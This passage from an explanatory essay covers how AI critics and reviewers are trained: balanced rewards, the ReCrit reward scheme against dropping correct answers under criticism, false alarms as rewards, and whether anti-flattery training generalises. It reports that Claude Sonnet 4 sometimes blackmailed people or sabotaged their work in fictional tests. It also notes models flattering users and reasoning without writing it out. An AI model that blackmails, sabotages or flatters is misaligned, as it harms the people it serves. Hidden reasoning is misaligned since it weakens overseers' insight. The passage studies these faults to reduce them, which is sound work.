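Even a reward for correct verdicts can produce a critic that rejects ideas by reflex if the training examples are unbalanced. If only 2% of ambitious frameworks are sound, as in the earlier example, a critic that rejects everything is right 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues avoided this in their reinforcement learning by using equal numbers of changes that helped, hurt and made no difference, so a critic that always predicted failure would be right only a third of the time.

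*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related danger that a model may learn to drop its answer whenever someone criticises it. Each model answered a science question, received a comment and answered again. The comment contained no new facts and was randomly critical, neutral or approving, so its tone was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The reward depended on both answers.

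| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These numbers make a model slightly reluctant to change its mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's first answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected rewards are:

keep the answer: 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p)

switch: (1 − p) − p

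Switching gives a higher expected reward only if p is below about 0.41. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the threshold would be 0.5. A model that is 45% confident in its answer should therefore keep it under these rewards, but switch if only the final answer is rewarded.

Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. Rewarding only the final answer gave little improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning tended to increase both useful corrections and harmful reversals, as we would expect if the model had just become more willing to change its answer. Xu and colleagues also used a separate model to settle the final answer after the exchange, which may account for some of the gain.

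A chatbot trained this way should be less likely to lower its score for the trust ledger from 8 to 5 just because the manager writes, "I'm starting to think this is nonsense." But the comments in training never contained a good argument, so it had no practice at recognising one. It might also keep the score at 8 when she points out that students leave every May regardless of their role.

A few false alarms can matter more in training than in a single review. *RLVP* (2026) describes a critic that caught every broken rule but had a false alarm rate of about 6%. When its verdicts served as the training reward, the model learned nothing useful, while a fixed rule worked in every run. A person can ignore a mistaken objection, as the manager can when a reviewer misunderstands her safety rules, but a model in training has only the reward to learn from.

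### Does the training carry over to new situations?

OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models, in published guidelines, not to flatter users. No training set can include every conversation in which a model might flatter the user, so the developers depend on what the model learns in some situations carrying over to others.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this with a much more serious fault in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged their work to achieve a goal. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

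A smaller set of quite different conversations, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice, worked better still. Training on these brought the rate down to about 1%, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on scenarios like the test.

To produce these conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude review each draft reply against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why, and then rewrite the reply. Training on conversations produced without this step left the rate at 19%. The same version of Claude wrote both the drafts and the rewrites, so a model can apparently improve its own work a great deal when it has a written standard to compare it with.

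If candour works the same way, developers should explain to a model why an inflated score harms the person who receives it and how a good reviewer weighs evidence. Thousands of examples of low scores might teach it only to give low scores. This extrapolates from blackmail, which is very different from overrating a theory about volunteers. A model can also explain why flattery is harmful and still miss what is wrong with the theory.

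Anthropic's researchers disagree somewhat about how well such training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A newer model's self-criticism may therefore reveal less about how it reached its verdict, even if the criticism sounds frank.

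The results in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more encouraging. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for ten known faults, and the best methods also worked in multi-turn audits and on a benchmark the agents had not trained against. However, public benchmarks already measure these faults, so the agents could see whether each attempt had helped.

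Developers have no such benchmark for ideas that a model and a user developed together, so they can't easily tell whether a newly critical model has become better at telling good ideas from bad ones or just stricter. To test this, they could collect long conversations about plans with known outcomes and have the model rate each plan at the end of its conversation, before and after the training. If the scores fell but AUROC didn't rise, the model would only have become stricter.
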